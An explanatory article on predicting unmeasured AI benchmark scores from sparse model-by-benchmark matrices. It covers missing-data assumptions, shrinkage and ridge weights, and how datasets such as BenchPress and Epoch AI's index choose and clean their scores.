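# Predicting Unmeasured AI Benchmark Scores from Sparse Evaluations

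## The prediction problem and the statistics it needs

Benchmark score prediction estimates an AI model's missing test results from the results that it and other models already have. A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule, such as a collection of competition mathematics problems or software bugs to repair. Developers compare models by their scores on dozens of benchmarks, but hardly any model has a score on all of them. Score prediction draws on the statistics of missing data, whose modern form dates from Rubin's *Inference and Missing Data* (1976), and on recommender systems, which predict how a viewer would rate a film from other viewers' ratings. Researchers now predict scores to save time and money, because evaluations can take several days and cost thousands of dollars (Zeng and Papailiopoulos, *You Don't Need to Run Every Eval*, 2026).

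### The score matrix

The data fit into a score matrix, a table with one row per model and one column per benchmark. Here is an invented example.

| | Maths | Science | Coding | Web tasks | Long documents |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 90 | 80 | 70 | – | 60 |
| Model B | 80 | 76 | – | 40 | – |
| Model C | 70 | – | 50 | 30 | 50 |
| Model D | – | 60 | 45 | – | – |

Thirteen of the twenty cells hold a score. Real tables are usually much emptier. The one that Zeng and Papailiopoulos compiled for their predictor, BenchPress, covers 84 models and 133 benchmarks, with scores in 23.3% of the cells. Prediction can work because scores are correlated across benchmarks. For example, models that score high in college chemistry usually score high in high-school chemistry too, so a score in one is good evidence about the other (Smola, *Submodular Benchmark Selection*, 2026).

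Blank cells can pose different prediction problems, depending on which other scores are known. Model B has scores in maths, science and web tasks but none in coding. Predicting its coding score means combining its other scores with whatever the scores of models A, C and D show about how coding relates to the other benchmarks.

If the table gains a new Model E that has been tested only on maths and science, the algebra changes little. The pretrained predictor MatrixFormer, from *Unifying matrix completion across domains with a synthetically pretrained foundation model* (2026), combines the older models' scores and the new models' few known scores in one partly observed matrix and fills in the rest. But the prediction is statistically harder, because Model E may be stronger than any other model in the table, and relations that held among its predecessors may not hold for it. Smola simulates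 this by setting whole models aside, estimating the correlations without them, and then predicting most of their scores from a selected few.

When nobody has run a benchmark, its column in the table is empty, so it has no average and no correlation with any other column. Any prediction must use information from outside the table. Park and colleagues (2025), for instance, had language models predict scores from text descriptions alone. Once several models have taken the new benchmark, ordinary gap filling becomes possible.

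This differs from estimating a model's score on one benchmark from a small part of its questions. *Benchmark Prediction with Sparse and Unpaired Cached Responses* (2026) treats that as a separate line of work, called query-efficient benchmarking. Earlier query-efficient methods need reference models' responses or scores on a common set of individual questions, whereas matrix-completion methods have used only total scores.

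### Regression with missing inputs

Take Model B as the target model and coding as the target benchmark. B's known scores are the inputs, which statisticians call covariates, and the models that do have a coding score are the training examples. Ordinary linear regression would look for the numbers b₀, b₁, b₂ and so on in

coding ≈ b₀ + b₁ × maths + b₂ × science + …

Each model lacks different inputs. Only Model A has maths, science and coding scores, and one example is not enough to fit three coefficients. Using one input at a time helps a little. Models A and C have both maths and coding scores, and a straight line through them predicts a coding score of 60 for Model B. Models A and D have both science and coding scores, and the line through them predicts 65. Each line fits its two training models perfectly, but the predictions for B differ by five points.

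More data would make both lines more stable, but no single set of weights would suit every model. Suppose that every benchmark is on a common scale with mean zero and standard deviation one, that the best formula for coding is 0.5 × maths + 0.3 × science, and that maths and science have a correlation of 0.8. For a model without a science score, the best linear guess at science is 0.8 × maths. Substituting that guess into the formula raises the weight on maths from 0.5 to 0.74, because maths is now also used to estimate science. Deleting the science term and keeping the 0.5 would give predictions that are too low for models that are strong in maths and too high for weak ones. Stempfle, Panahi and Johansson (2022), in *Sharing Pattern Submodels for Prediction with Missing Values*, prove the general version of this correction for inputs with a joint Gaussian distribution.

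So the right weights depend on the missingness pattern, the record of which scores a model has and which it lacks. With d inputs there can be up to 2ᵈ patterns (Bertsimas, Delarue and Pauphilet, *Adaptive Optimization for Prediction with Missing Data*, 2024). Predicting one column of the BenchPress matrix from the other 132 allows about 5 × 10³⁹ patterns. At most 84 can occur, because the matrix has only 84 models, but with this many columns nearly every model could well have its own pattern.

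Linearity is a further assumption. Even when the best predictor from a complete set of scores is linear, the best predictor from an incomplete set may not be linear. *Minimax rate of consistency for linear models with missing values* (2022) gives an example in which a missing input depends nonlinearly on the observed ones.

### Bias, variance and noise

A standard decomposition separates the sources of prediction error. The derivation follows *Neural Networks and the Bias/Variance Dilemma* (Geman, Bienenstock and Doursat, 1992). Let y be the target model's score, and let t be the average score of all models that share its inputs. The difference y − t has mean zero and variance σ². Let p be the prediction, which depends on the training examples in the table, and let a be the average of p over many hypothetical draws of the table.

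Split the error as y − p = (y − t) + (t − p), then square it and take the expectation, E. The cross term is twice the expectation of (y − t)(t − p). It vanishes, because y − t averages zero and is independent of the training examples that fixed p. That leaves

E[(y − p)²] = σ² + E[(t − p)²].

Next write t − p = (t − a) + (a − p) and square again. Here t − a is a fixed number and a − p averages zero, so the cross term vanishes once more:

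E[(y − p)²] = (t − a)² + E[(p − a)²] + σ².

The right-hand side is squared bias plus variance plus noise. Bias is the error that would remain after averaging predictions over infinitely many training tables, and variance is how much the prediction changes from one table to the next. Noise is the variation in the score that the inputs don't explain. Part of it is variation between runs, which Zeng and Papailiopoulos put at 1 to 3 points even with identical prompts. The rest comes from real differences between models that score similarly on the known benchmarks. A better method of fitting cannot reduce the noise term, but adding a well-chosen input can.

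Missing scores create a trade-off between bias and variance. Fitting a separate regression to each missingness pattern gives every formula the right form, but each is fitted to few examples, so its variance is high. Fitting one set of weights to all patterns, with zeros in place of missing scores, uses every example. However, the weight on maths then settles somewhere between 0.5 and 0.74, which is wrong both for models with a science score and for those without one. Stempfle and colleagues look for a compromise in which they let each pattern's weights differ from a shared set but penalize the differences.

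A predictor overfits when it follows chance details of its training examples so closely that it does well on them and worse on new cases. The two lines for Model B are a crude example. Each has zero error on its training models because a line fitted to two points passes through both. Geman and colleagues describe two extremes. A curve through every data point has no bias at those points, but its variance there equals the variance of the noise. A function chosen without looking at the data has no variance and very likely a large bias. The best predictor usually lies between these extremes, and it is not always close to the fixed function. *New Methods of Enhancing Prediction Accuracy in Linear Models with Missing Data* (Fakharian, Esmaeili and Marvasti, 2017) even recommends "controlled over-fitting".

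### Shrinkage

Accepting some bias can reduce an estimate's total error, even when we are estimating a single number. Suppose a model's true score on a benchmark is 2 points above the average, and a short test run measures this deviation with noise of standard deviation 4. If we estimate the deviation as c times the measurement, with c between 0 and 1, the estimate is 2c on average. Its squared bias is therefore 4(1 − c)², and its variance is 16c².

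| c | Squared bias | Variance | Expected squared error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 16 | 16 |
| 0.5 | 1 | 4 | 5 |
| 0.2 | 2.56 | 0.64 | 3.2 |
| 0 | 4 | 0 | 4 |

Taking the measurement at face value (c = 1) is the only unbiased choice, but it has by far the largest error in the table. Ignoring the measurement and predicting the average gives a quarter of that error, and c = 0.2 gives the smallest. Pulling an estimate toward a default in this way is called shrinkage. The errors here are measured from the true deviation, so they don't include the noise term. Measuring them against a second run of the same test would add 16 to every total and leave the order unchanged.

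The best c depends on the true deviation, which is unknown. It equals the squared true deviation divided by the sum of that square and the noise variance, here 4/(4 + 16) = 0.2. Shrinking based on a bad guess of the deviation can increase the error. For a model that is really 8 points above the average, the best c is 0.8, and using c = 0.2 gives an expected squared error of 41.6, compared with 16 without shrinkage.

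We can estimate c from many models at once, without knowing any model's true deviation. Measured deviations spread more widely than true ones because noise adds variance. If the measured deviations of many models have a mean square of 20, and the noise is known to contribute 16, then the true deviations have a mean square of about 4, which gives c = 4/20 = 0.2.

James and Stein turned this reasoning into a theorem in 1961. It applies to four or more quantities measured with independent normal errors of equal and known variance. Shrinking the measurements toward their common average, by an amount computed from the data, gives a lower expected total squared error than using the raw measurements, whatever the true values are. The textbook chapter *James–Stein Estimation and Ridge Regression* applies the method to partly artificial data on the batting averages of 18 baseball players in the 1970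 season. It predicts each player's average for the rest of the season from his first 90 attempts, and shrinkage cut the total squared error from 0.0425 to 0.0218.

The theorem applies to the total error across players, not to the error for each player. In 1,000 simulations based on the same players, shrinkage made the estimates worse for four of the 18, the two best hitters and the two worst. For the best hitter, Roberto Clemente, the typical error rose from 0.049 to 0.077. Capping how far shrinkage could move any estimate reduced Clemente's error to 0.056 and kept most of the gain for the others. The same problem matters for AI models, since a new frontier model is often interesting because it may be exceptional, and shrinkage pulls its predicted scores toward those of ordinary models.

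### Why a score is missing

The calculations so far use only the scores in the table, so their reliability also depends on why the other scores are missing. Rubin asked when an analyst can ignore the process that causes data to be missing, and statisticians have since sorted these processes into three classes.

Scores are missing completely at random (MCAR) if whether a score is missing is unrelated to the value of any score, observed or missing. For example, a laboratory that can run only half of its evaluations might choose the pairs of model and benchmark at random. Its scores would then be a random sample of the full set, so it would have less data but no selection bias.

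Scores are missing at random (MAR) if, given the observed data, whether a score is absent does not depend on the absent values. Despite the name, the gaps can follow a strong pattern. Suppose a team runs a costly web-task benchmark on 90% of the models with a published coding score above 60 and on 10% of the rest, choosing at random within each group. The groups are equally large, and their true web-task averages are 50 and 20. The average over all models is then 35, but the average of the observed scores is about 47. Because the published coding scores identify each model's group, the team can correct this bias by averaging within each group and weighting the groups equally, which gives an estimate of about 35.

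Scores are missing not at random (MNAR) when the observed data cannot account for the gaps. Suppose a developer runs the web-task benchmark, dislikes the result and leaves it out of the release announcement. Sorting by coding score no longer helps, because between two models with equal coding scores, the one that did worse on web tasks is more likely to be missing its web-task score. Predictions fitted to the published scores will therefore tend to be too high. In such cases, the gap is itself evidence about the missing score, so the best predictor in the analysis by Stempfle and colleagues uses the missingness pattern along with the observed scores.

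Seaman, Galati and colleagues (2013), in *What Is Meant by “Missing at Random”?*, note that Rubin's paper defined MAR but did not mention MCAR. It used a companion condition, that the observed data are "observed at random". They also found that later authors used MAR in two senses. Rubin's definition concerns only the gaps that occurred, while most later writers require the condition to hold for every set of gaps that might have occurred. Mealli and Rubin (2015), in *Clarifying missing at random and related definitions*, name the stricter condition "missing always at random". Rubin showed that the weaker condition is enough for likelihood-based and Bayesian estimates, provided that the parameters governing the gaps are distinct from those governing the data.

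The data can only partly determine which class a score matrix belongs to. Zeng and Papailiopoulos report that popular models on popular benchmarks account for a disproportionate share of the filled cells, which makes MCAR doubtful for public scores. Except in special circumstances, however, the data cannot distinguish MAR from MNAR, as Bertsimas and colleagues stress, because the test would need the missing scores. That distinction has to be based on knowledge of who ran each benchmark and how they decided what to publish.

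## Assembling the score matrix

When adding a score, whoever builds a score matrix has to record who measured it and how, because the number alone doesn't show either. The builder also decides which scores to keep, and those decisions determine what a predictor trained on the matrix will predict. Zeng and Papailiopoulos document their decisions for the BenchPress matrix step by step.

### Collecting scores

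Zeng and Papailiopoulos began with a few widely discussed models, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7, and went through every official source for each one: the release blog post, the system card (a developer's report on testing and safety), the technical report, and the model card on the hosting site Hugging Face. Developers usually print competitors' scores next to their own, so each source led to more models. They searched those models' sources in the same way until no new models turned up, then filled gaps from six public leaderboards. By May 2026 the matrix covered 188 models and 316 benchmarks, with scores in 4,493 of its 59,408 cells (7.6%).

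Two sources that report the same score may both rely on a single measurement. *The novelty exposed* (2026) covers 40 technical reports on open-weight models, which anyone can download. In 22 of them, the developers copied some or all of the comparison scores from other reports. They reran the comparison models under one setup in only eight. A competitor's score is therefore worth tracing back to where it first appeared.

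Zeng and Papailiopoulos write that roughly half of the scores in their matrix come from sources other than the model's own developer, but in a figure caption they attribute about four in five to the developer's own materials. The two figures would be consistent if the second included scores that one developer published for another's model. The difference matters because, as they acknowledge, developers' scores may be optimistic compared with independent ones.

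### When sources disagree

When a cell has several reported scores, Zeng and Papailiopoulos take the one from the release blog post, or failing that, from the system card, the technical report, the Hugging Face model card or the leaderboards, in that order. Between sources of equal rank, they prefer the most recent. In their example record, GPT-5.2 scores 100 on AIME 2025, a mathematics competition with 30 problems. That score comes from the release post, and they keep the model card's score of 99 as an alternative.

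This order puts the announcement first and the independent leaderboard last, so when sources conflict, the matrix uses the score the developer advertised. A predictor trained on the matrix estimates roughly what the public record would show for a model. Zeng and Papailiopoulos state that it does not estimate the result of a controlled re-evaluation under a single configuration.

*Every Eval Ever* (Batzner, Nelaturu and colleagues, 2026) takes the opposite approach to conflicting scores and keeps every valid record. Its community collection spans 22,235 models and 2,273 benchmarks. For example, it includes scores of both 63.7 and 48.8 for Meta's LLaMA 65B on MMLU, a test of general knowledge. Evaluators got these scores using different harnesses, the software that prompts a model and marks its answers, and the maintainers don't rule on which is correct. Anyone who wants one number per cell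 still has to choose, often with little information to guide the choice. In 98% of the records, the service or software that ran the model is unknown or missing.

### One setting per model

Many current models can run at several levels of reasoning effort, with or without tools. Zeng and Papailiopoulos fix one setting per model, usually the one the developer emphasizes.

The research group Epoch AI has a different rule for its Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines 59 benchmarks into one scale and currently ranks 264 models. For each benchmark, it takes a model's highest score across reasoning efforts and hosting providers, because the index is meant to capture the upper end of what the model can do. It merges results only if they share a model name and a release date, so versions of GPT-4o released on different dates stay separate.

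Taking the maximum of several noisy results biases the score upward. Suppose that several settings are equally good and each result has independent, normally distributed noise with a standard deviation of 2 points. A single result is right on average, but the best of two is on average about 1.1 points too high, and the best of four about 2.1. This gives frequently tested models a small advantage over models tested once. The maximum can also come from a different setting on each benchmark, in which case the row doesn't describe any single configuration that a user could run.

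Epoch AI's scores are more consistent within columns than BenchPress's. Epoch runs 13 of the benchmarks itself, takes scores for 32 from external leaderboards, and uses developers' reports for the other 14, mostly older tests such as MMLU. A setup that raises every score in a column by the same amount does little harm, because a predictor can subtract the column's average. BenchPress mixes types of source within a column, so a setup that raises only some models' scores can make those models look more capable.

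### How much the setup changes a score

The size of the problem varies a lot between benchmarks. GPQA Diamond, a set of 198 difficult multiple-choice science questions, is one of the simplest to run. In Epoch AI's *Why benchmarking is hard*, the open-weight model gpt-oss averaged between 74% and 80% on it, depending on the prompt and the temperature (a setting that controls randomness). With 198 questions, a score near 77% has a standard error of about 3 points, so chance could explain that spread. Epoch AI also compared published scores for eight leading models with its own runs. The largest gap was 2.8 points, and none was statistically significant. But Anthropic reported 65% for the October 2024 version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet, while Epoch AI measured an average of 55% over 16 runs.

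Scores differ more when a model works as an agent, because it then depends on a scaffold, the software that supplies its tools and manages its steps. According to Epoch AI, switching scaffolds changes scores on SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 real software problems, by up to 11% for GPT-5 and up to 15% for Kimi K2 Thinking. The developer MiniMax reported a 23-point difference on tau-bench, a simulated customer-service test, between its own programming interface and the standard one. Tools also affect scores in mathematics. OpenAI reported that o3-mini solved over 32% of the problems in FrontierMath, a very hard benchmark, when prompted to use Python. The model scored 11% with Epoch AI's scaffold, according to the forum post *Don't over-update on FrontierMath results*.

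Some differences are plain faults. Berriche, Shalby and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmark Scores Are Pipeline-Dependent*, audited eight cybersecurity benchmarks with ten models. One benchmark cut off every response at the first line break. Qwen3.6 writes out its reasoning before it answers, so the harness received nothing to mark, and fixing the fault raised the model's score by 85.9 points. Typical effects were much smaller:

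| Choice | Median effect (points) | Largest effect (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Rule for extracting the answer | 1.3 | 79.7 |
| Marking written answers or comparing the probabilities of the options | 2.8 | 40.9 |
| Prompt mode | 7 | 40 |

Setup differences are thus mostly modest, but a few are enormous. A method that minimizes squared error is sensitive to these outliers, though they may barely affect the median error of its predictions. Even modest differences limit how accurate a predictor can appear in a test. If setup noise is normally distributed with a standard deviation of 3 points, a predictor that produced every underlying score exactly would still have a median error of about 2 points against the reported scores.

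The choice of scores for the matrix should depend on its intended use. A buyer comparing announcements may want the developer's best published figure. A laboratory considering skipping its own SWE-bench run needs the score in its own scaffold, which could differ from the published figure by more than ten points. It could rerun several older models in that scaffold and enter the results as a separate column, so the predictor can learn how scores from the two setups relate.

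### Merging near-duplicates

Researchers usually test a predictor by hiding a known score, predicting it and measuring the error. This test underestimates the error for an entirely new model if the table contains near-duplicate rows. Suppose the table has separate rows for the same model at high and medium reasoning effort, and their scores are always within a point of each other. When the high-effort coding score is hidden, copying the medium-effort score gives an error of at most one point. An entirely new model has no near-duplicate to copy from. If half of the hidden scores have a near-duplicate and an average error of 1 point, and the other half have an average error of 7, the overall average is 4, but a user with a new model should expect an error of 7.

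Duplicate columns cause the same problem, so Zeng and Papailiopoulos keep one row per model and one column per family of benchmarks. If the chosen version of a benchmark has no score, they may fill the cell with a score from another version on the same scale and mark the substitution, but they exclude versions on a different scale. Merging left 181 models, 304 benchmarks and 4,177 scores.

Some closely related benchmarks remain in the final list. It includes two modes of the coding benchmark Aider Polyglot and three forms of Humanity's Last Exam, a broad test of expert knowledge: the full set, a text-only set, and a version with tools. Two measures of hallucination, LongFact-Concepts and LongFact-Objects, correlate at 0.997, and a linear fit on LongFact-Objects predicts LongFact-Concepts with a median error of 0.37 points. The matrix also has a column for the Artificial Analysis Intelligence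 Index, which is itself a composite of benchmark results. These columns probably make the measured errors a little lower than they would be for unrelated tests.

Even a difference in spelling can create duplicates. Batzner and colleagues list "Claude-3.5-Sonnet", with 610 results, and "Claude 3.5 Sonnet", with 604, among the most tested models in Every Eval Ever. Treating these as two models would split the scores across two rows, and a score hidden in one row to test predictions could still be visible in the other.

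New versions of a benchmark need different handling because their scores may not mean the same thing as the old ones. In June 2026, Epoch AI released a second version of FrontierMath that addressed errors in 42% of the problems, according to its *FrontierMath Tiers 1-3 (v2)* (2026). The changelog in Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)* (2026) lists 123 problems corrected and five removed in Tiers 1 to 3, and 12 corrected and seven removed in Tier 4, the hardest tier.

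For its index, Epoch AI rescales the old FrontierMath scores so that the highest achievable score becomes 100%. The error rate in Tiers 1 to 3 was 43%, so the highest achievable score was 57%. An old score of 30% therefore becomes 30/57, or about 53%. This assumes that models scored zero on the faulty problems. Without the adjustment, a column that mixed both versions would make models with only old scores look weaker than they were. If a model has taken both versions, only the new score counts. The BenchPress snapshot from May 2026 predates the new version. Epoch AI also rescales multiple-choice tests so that random guessing scores zero. With four options, 70% becomes (70 − 25)/75, or 60%.

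### Dropping thin rows and columns

Even after merging, most rows and columns held few scores. Zeng and Papailiopoulos set a minimum number of scores for each model and each benchmark. Removing a benchmark can push a model below its minimum, and removing that model can do the same to another benchmark, so they repeat the filter until nothing changes. They tried these thresholds, using the same predictor each time:

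| Minimum scores per model | Minimum scores per benchmark | Scores kept | Cells filled | Median absolute error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| none | none | 4,177 | 7.6% | 4.92 |
| 10 | 8 | 3,201 | 17.5% | 4.64 |
| 10 | 12 | 2,795 | 21.7% | 4.52 |
| 10 | 16 | 2,246 | 28.6% | 4.79 |
| **15** | **8** | **2,604** | **23.3%** | **4.63** |
| 15 | 12 | 1,811 | 36.7% | 3.92 |
| 15 | 16 | 1,337 | 47.6% | 3.83 |
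| 20 | 8 | 1,885 | 35.0% | 4.05 |
| 20 | 12 | 1,353 | 47.8% | 3.91 |
| 20 | 16 | 0 | – | – |

They chose thresholds of 15 and 8, which leave 84 models and 133 benchmarks, and they consider other choices equally reasonable. The errors in the table don't show which thresholds are best, because each row is tested only on the scores that its own thresholds keep. With thresholds of 15 and 16, only 53 models and 53 benchmarks remain. Predictions there may be better because the matrix is denser, or because the remaining scores are easier to predict.

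Filtering by coverage also favors the models that people test most. The chosen thresholds removed 97 of 181 models and 171 of 304 benchmarks from the merged pool, but only 38% of the scores. Five developers (OpenAI, Google, Anthropic, Alibaba and DeepSeek) account for 63 of the 84 remaining models. A model from a small laboratory with six published scores would not qualify, although its owner might have the most use for a prediction, and the error measured on the remaining models may not apply to it. Coverage may also depend on how well a model did, since developers choose which scores to publish. Epoch AI's index requires only four scores per model, though it leaves out models released before 2023.

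Every Eval Ever, an unfiltered collection, has roughly 230,000 results, which would fill less than 0.5% of a table with all of its models and benchmarks. The part with responses to individual questions is denser and includes 165 models and 36 benchmarks. *Benchmark Prediction with Sparse and Unpaired Cached Responses* reports that even this part covers only 15% of the possible pairs of model and benchmark, and that 59% of model pairs have no benchmark in common. Two such models can be compared only indirectly, for example through a third model that shares a benchmark with each. When Zeng and Papailiopoulos applied their own rules to the whole collection, they got a table of 653 models and 498 benchmarks, with scores in about 7.7% of the cells.

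### What to record for each cell

Later users can revisit these choices only if the builder records enough about each score. The following list combines the cell records of Zeng and Papailiopoulos, the format of Batzner and colleagues, and the nine configuration fields that Berriche and colleagues standardize. It also adds an entry for empty cells.

| Field | What to enter |
|---|---|
| Model | Exact version, release date, reasoning effort, tools, scaffold, hosting provider |
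| Benchmark | Version, subset of questions, scale, whether higher is better |
| Score | Value, number of questions, number of runs, standard error |
| Source | Link, type of source, who ran the test, whether the score is a copy |
| Dates | When the test ran and when the score entered the table |
| Prompt and generation | Prompt template, chat format, decoding settings, token limit, stop sequences |
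| Marking | Answer extraction, scoring rule, treatment of unanswered questions, method of averaging |
| Alternatives | Other reported scores and the reason for preferring this one |
| Empty cell | Reason for the absence, or "unknown" |

The way unanswered questions are counted can noticeably change a score. OpenAI ran only 477 of the 500 SWE-bench Verified problems for o3 and o4-mini because of infrastructure trouble. A model that solves 70% of those 477 would score 66.8% if the other 23 counted as failures.

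People who build score matrices rarely record why a cell is empty. The BenchPress release has one record per observed score and none for empty cells. Batzner and colleagues provide a field for refusals, timeouts and interface errors, but it applies to individual questions. For a whole cell, it is useful to record whether nobody ran the test, the developer ran it and withheld the result, the run failed, the model cannot take the test (a text-only model on an image benchmark, for example), or the curator removed the score. If the reason is not known, "unknown" is a better entry than "not run", which would make a withheld score look like a harmless gap.

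## Shrinkage when each model has different scores missing

A simple predictor needs only the average and standard deviation of each benchmark and the correlation between each pair of benchmarks. These are enough to compute weights for any combination of known scores, so the same estimates work for models with different scores missing. But in a sparse matrix, many of the correlations come from only a handful of models. Small errors in these correlations can change the weights a lot, and shrinkage reduces this effect.

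### Predicting from correlations

The first step is to put every benchmark on a common scale by subtracting its average and dividing by its standard deviation. A standardized score of 1 is then one standard deviation above average. Let z₁, z₂ and so on be the target model's known scores in these units. Let R be the matrix of correlations among the known benchmarks, and let r be the list of their correlations with the target benchmark. Smola predicts the target score as b₁z₁ + b₂z₂ + …, with weights

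b = (R + λI)⁻¹ r.

The matrix I is the identity, so λI adds λ to each diagonal entry of R. Multiplying the prediction by the target benchmark's standard deviation and adding that benchmark's average converts it back to score points.

With λ = 0, this formula gives the conditional mean of a multivariate Gaussian distribution. If scores followed a joint bell curve, this would be the average target score among all models with the same known scores. Real scores don't follow one; Smola's tests rejected normality for all 57 MMLU subjects, for example. But for any distribution with these means and correlations, the formula still gives the linear predictor with the smallest expected squared error. A nonlinear predictor could do better, but when Smola transformed scores before fitting to account for the limits of the score scale, accuracy fell on three of the four main matrices and didn't change on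 the fourth.

With λ above zero, the method is called ridge regression. Its weights minimize the expected squared error plus λ times the sum of the squared weights, so a weight is large only if it reduces the error enough to offset the penalty it adds. Smola uses a small penalty, λ = 0.01.

Suppose that the target is a web-task benchmark and that the known scores are in coding and debugging. Coding correlates 0.8 with web tasks, debugging correlates 0.7 with them, and the two known benchmarks correlate 0.9 with each other. The weights solve two equations:

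(1 + λ)b₁ + 0.9b₂ = 0.8

0.9b₁ + (1 + λ)b₂ = 0.7

Without a penalty, the weights are 0.895 for coding and −0.105 for debugging. Debugging correlates strongly with web tasks, but its weight is negative because that correlation, 0.7, is slightly below the 0.9 × 0.8 = 0.72 expected if debugging were related to web tasks only through coding. With λ = 0.5, the weights are 0.396 for coding and 0.229 for debugging.

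The first solution is optimal if the correlations are exact, but it is sensitive to errors in them. With 20 models, an estimated correlation of 0.8 has a standard error of about 0.08. If the estimate for coding is 0.05 too high and the one for debugging is 0.05 too low, the unpenalized weights jump to 1.395 and −0.605, while the weights for λ = 0.5 only move to 0.479 and 0.146. The next table gives the expected squared error as a share of the target's variance, so predicting the average for every model would give 1. The last column averages the results for these estimation errors and for the same errors with opposite signs.

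| λ | Coding weight | Debugging weight | Error, exact correlations | Error, correlations off by 0.05 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.895 | −0.105 | 0.358 | 0.408 |
| 0.01 | 0.847 | −0.062 | 0.358 | 0.400 |
| 0.1 | 0.625 | 0.125 | 0.372 | 0.384 |
| 0.5 | 0.396 | 0.229 | 0.418 | 0.420 |

A penalty of 0.1 is best when the correlations are slightly wrong. A penalty of 0.5 makes the weights very stable, but it adds more error through bias than it removes through stability. It also pulls predictions for strong models toward the average. For a model two standard deviations above average on both known benchmarks, the prediction falls from 1.58 to 1.25 standard deviations above average. If the web-task scores have a standard deviation of 15 points, the drop is 5 points.

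### Estimating correlations from an incomplete table

The pairwise method computes the correlation between two benchmarks from all the models that have scores on both, which may be few. The BenchPress matrix has 8,778 pairs of benchmarks and only 2,604 scores. If the filled cells were scattered at random, two benchmarks would have 4.6 models in common on average. In practice, the number is higher for popular pairs and may be zero for obscure ones. In Smola's version of the method, the correlation for a pair with no shared models starts at zero.

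Because each correlation comes from a different set of models, the estimates can be inconsistent. If A and B correlate at 0.9, and B and C do too, then A and C must correlate at 0.62 or more, but the pairwise estimate could still be 0.5. The unpenalized formula would then imply that A and B together explain 132% of the variance in C. Smola repairs such correlation matrices by raising any negative eigenvalue to a tiny positive number and rescaling the diagonal to one.

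Pairwise estimates also require the models with both scores to be representative, which is guaranteed only if scores are missing completely at random (MCAR). *Handling Covariate Mismatch in Federated Linear Prediction* (Ayme and Khellaf, 2026) studies hospitals that record different measurements on their patients and pool only summary statistics. Each hospital corresponds to a group of AI models with the same missingness pattern. Ayme and Khellaf prove that, under MCAR, weights computed from pairwise estimates approach the best linear weights as the data grow, even for a pattern that never occurred in training. This requires every pair of measurements in the new pattern to have some chance of appearing together in the training data.

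The other method is expectation maximization (EM). It starts with a rough estimate of the means and correlations and fills each gap in the table with the conditional mean given that model's known scores. It then recomputes the means and correlations from the completed table, and repeats both steps until the estimates barely change.

EM must also account for the uncertainty in the filled-in values. Suppose two benchmarks have a correlation of 0.8, and a model scores 1 on the first and has no score on the second. EM fills in 0.8 and records a remaining variance of 1 − 0.8² = 0.36. When it recomputes the second benchmark's variance, this model contributes 0.8² + 0.36 = 1. Without the 0.36, EM would treat the missing scores as if they lay exactly on the regression line, and would overestimate the correlation between the benchmarks.

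EM needs only the weaker assumption that scores are missing at random (MAR). In the earlier example of a team that ran web tasks mostly on strong coders, the observed web-task average was 47 but the true average was 35. EM would give the untested models lower web-task scores because their coding scores are low, which would move the average toward 35. This works only if the relation between coding and web-task scores is roughly linear over the whole range, including where few models have web-task scores. Smola's predictor takes only the correlations from EM and still centers each benchmark on the average of its observed scores. Smola also considers MAR unlikely for benchmark data, because whether a model has a score depends on its age, provider and popularity.

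The weaker assumption did not make EM more accurate in Smola's comparison. The next table shows R², the share of score variance that the predictions explain, when a fixed rule picks five benchmarks as inputs. An R² of zero is no better than predicting the average. The BenchPress matrix is an earlier version, with 83 models, 49 benchmarks and 34% of cells filled. The pooled matrix combines nine leaderboards and has 118 models, 114 benchmarks and 31% of cells filled.

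| Estimate of the correlations | R², BenchPress | R², pooled matrix |
|---|---|---|
| EM, default settings | 0.053 | 0.614 |
| Pairwise | 0.291 | 0.619 |
| EM, correlations shrunk by 30% | 0.153 | 0.583 |
| EM, stopped earlier | 0.210 | 0.632 |
| EM, run longer | −0.137 | – |

On BenchPress, every change that made EM fit the data less closely seemed to help, and running it longer seemed to hurt, as one would expect from overfitting, but none of these differences was statistically significant. The 95% interval for the gain from pairwise correlations ran from −0.040 to 0.517. Each change could also alter which five benchmarks the rule picked, but that doesn't explain all of the gain from pairwise correlations, which still raised R² from 0.120 to 0.230 when the five benchmarks were drawn at random. Smola kept EM as the default to avoid choosing an estimator after seeing the results.

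### When an input is missing

Now suppose the target model has no debugging score. Only one equation remains, and without a penalty the weight on coding is 0.8. A common shortcut is to fill the gap with the benchmark's average, which is zero in standardized units, and keep the old weights. This leaves the weight on coding at 0.895, which is too high. That weight was calculated together with a debugging term that would subtract a little from the prediction for a strong coder, but the term is now zero.

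The correction from the earlier maths and science example gives the correct weight, 0.895 + 0.9 × (−0.105) = 0.8. Ayme and Khellaf prove that this correction gives the best linear predictor as long as scores are MCAR, even when the inputs are not Gaussian.

| Known scores | Coding weight | Debugging weight | Expected squared error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both | 0.895 | −0.105 | 0.358 |
| Coding only | 0.8 | – | 0.36 |
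| Debugging only | – | 0.7 | 0.51 |
| Neither | – | – | 1 |

Using a weight of 0.895 instead of 0.8 does little harm here, raising the expected squared error from 0.36 to 0.369. The shortcut fails badly if the coding score is missing instead. Debugging would keep its weight of −0.105, so a model that was good at debugging would get a below-average prediction for web tasks. The expected error would be 1.16, which is worse than ignoring the debugging score.

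### One regression per pattern

The table above contains four predictors, one for each missingness pattern. *Linear predictor on linearly-generated data with missing values* (Le Morvan, Prost and colleagues, 2020) shows that the best predictor generally has this form, with a separate linear formula for each pattern, when the scores within each pattern follow a Gaussian distribution. Because the formula changes with the pattern, the predictor as a whole is not linear in the scores.

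The obvious way to fit a predictor when models have different scores missing is to group the training models by which scores are missing and fit a regression to each group. With d inputs, that takes up to 2ᵈ regressions, with 2ᵈ⁻¹(d + 2) coefficients in total, counting the constants. That is 8 coefficients for two inputs, 112 for five, 6,144 for ten and about 11.5 million for twenty. Le Morvan and colleagues prove that, if a fixed share of the possible patterns can occur, the excess error of this method is at least of order 2ᵈ/n, where n is the number of training examples. Each extra input therefore doubles the data needed to keep this bound the same.

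They also study a much smaller approximation, with only 2d + 1 coefficients, which fills gaps with zeros and adds a yes-or-no indicator for whether each input is missing. The indicators let the prediction shift up or down when a score is missing, but they don't change the weights on the other scores. The approximation therefore doesn't help in the coding example, where those weights need to change.

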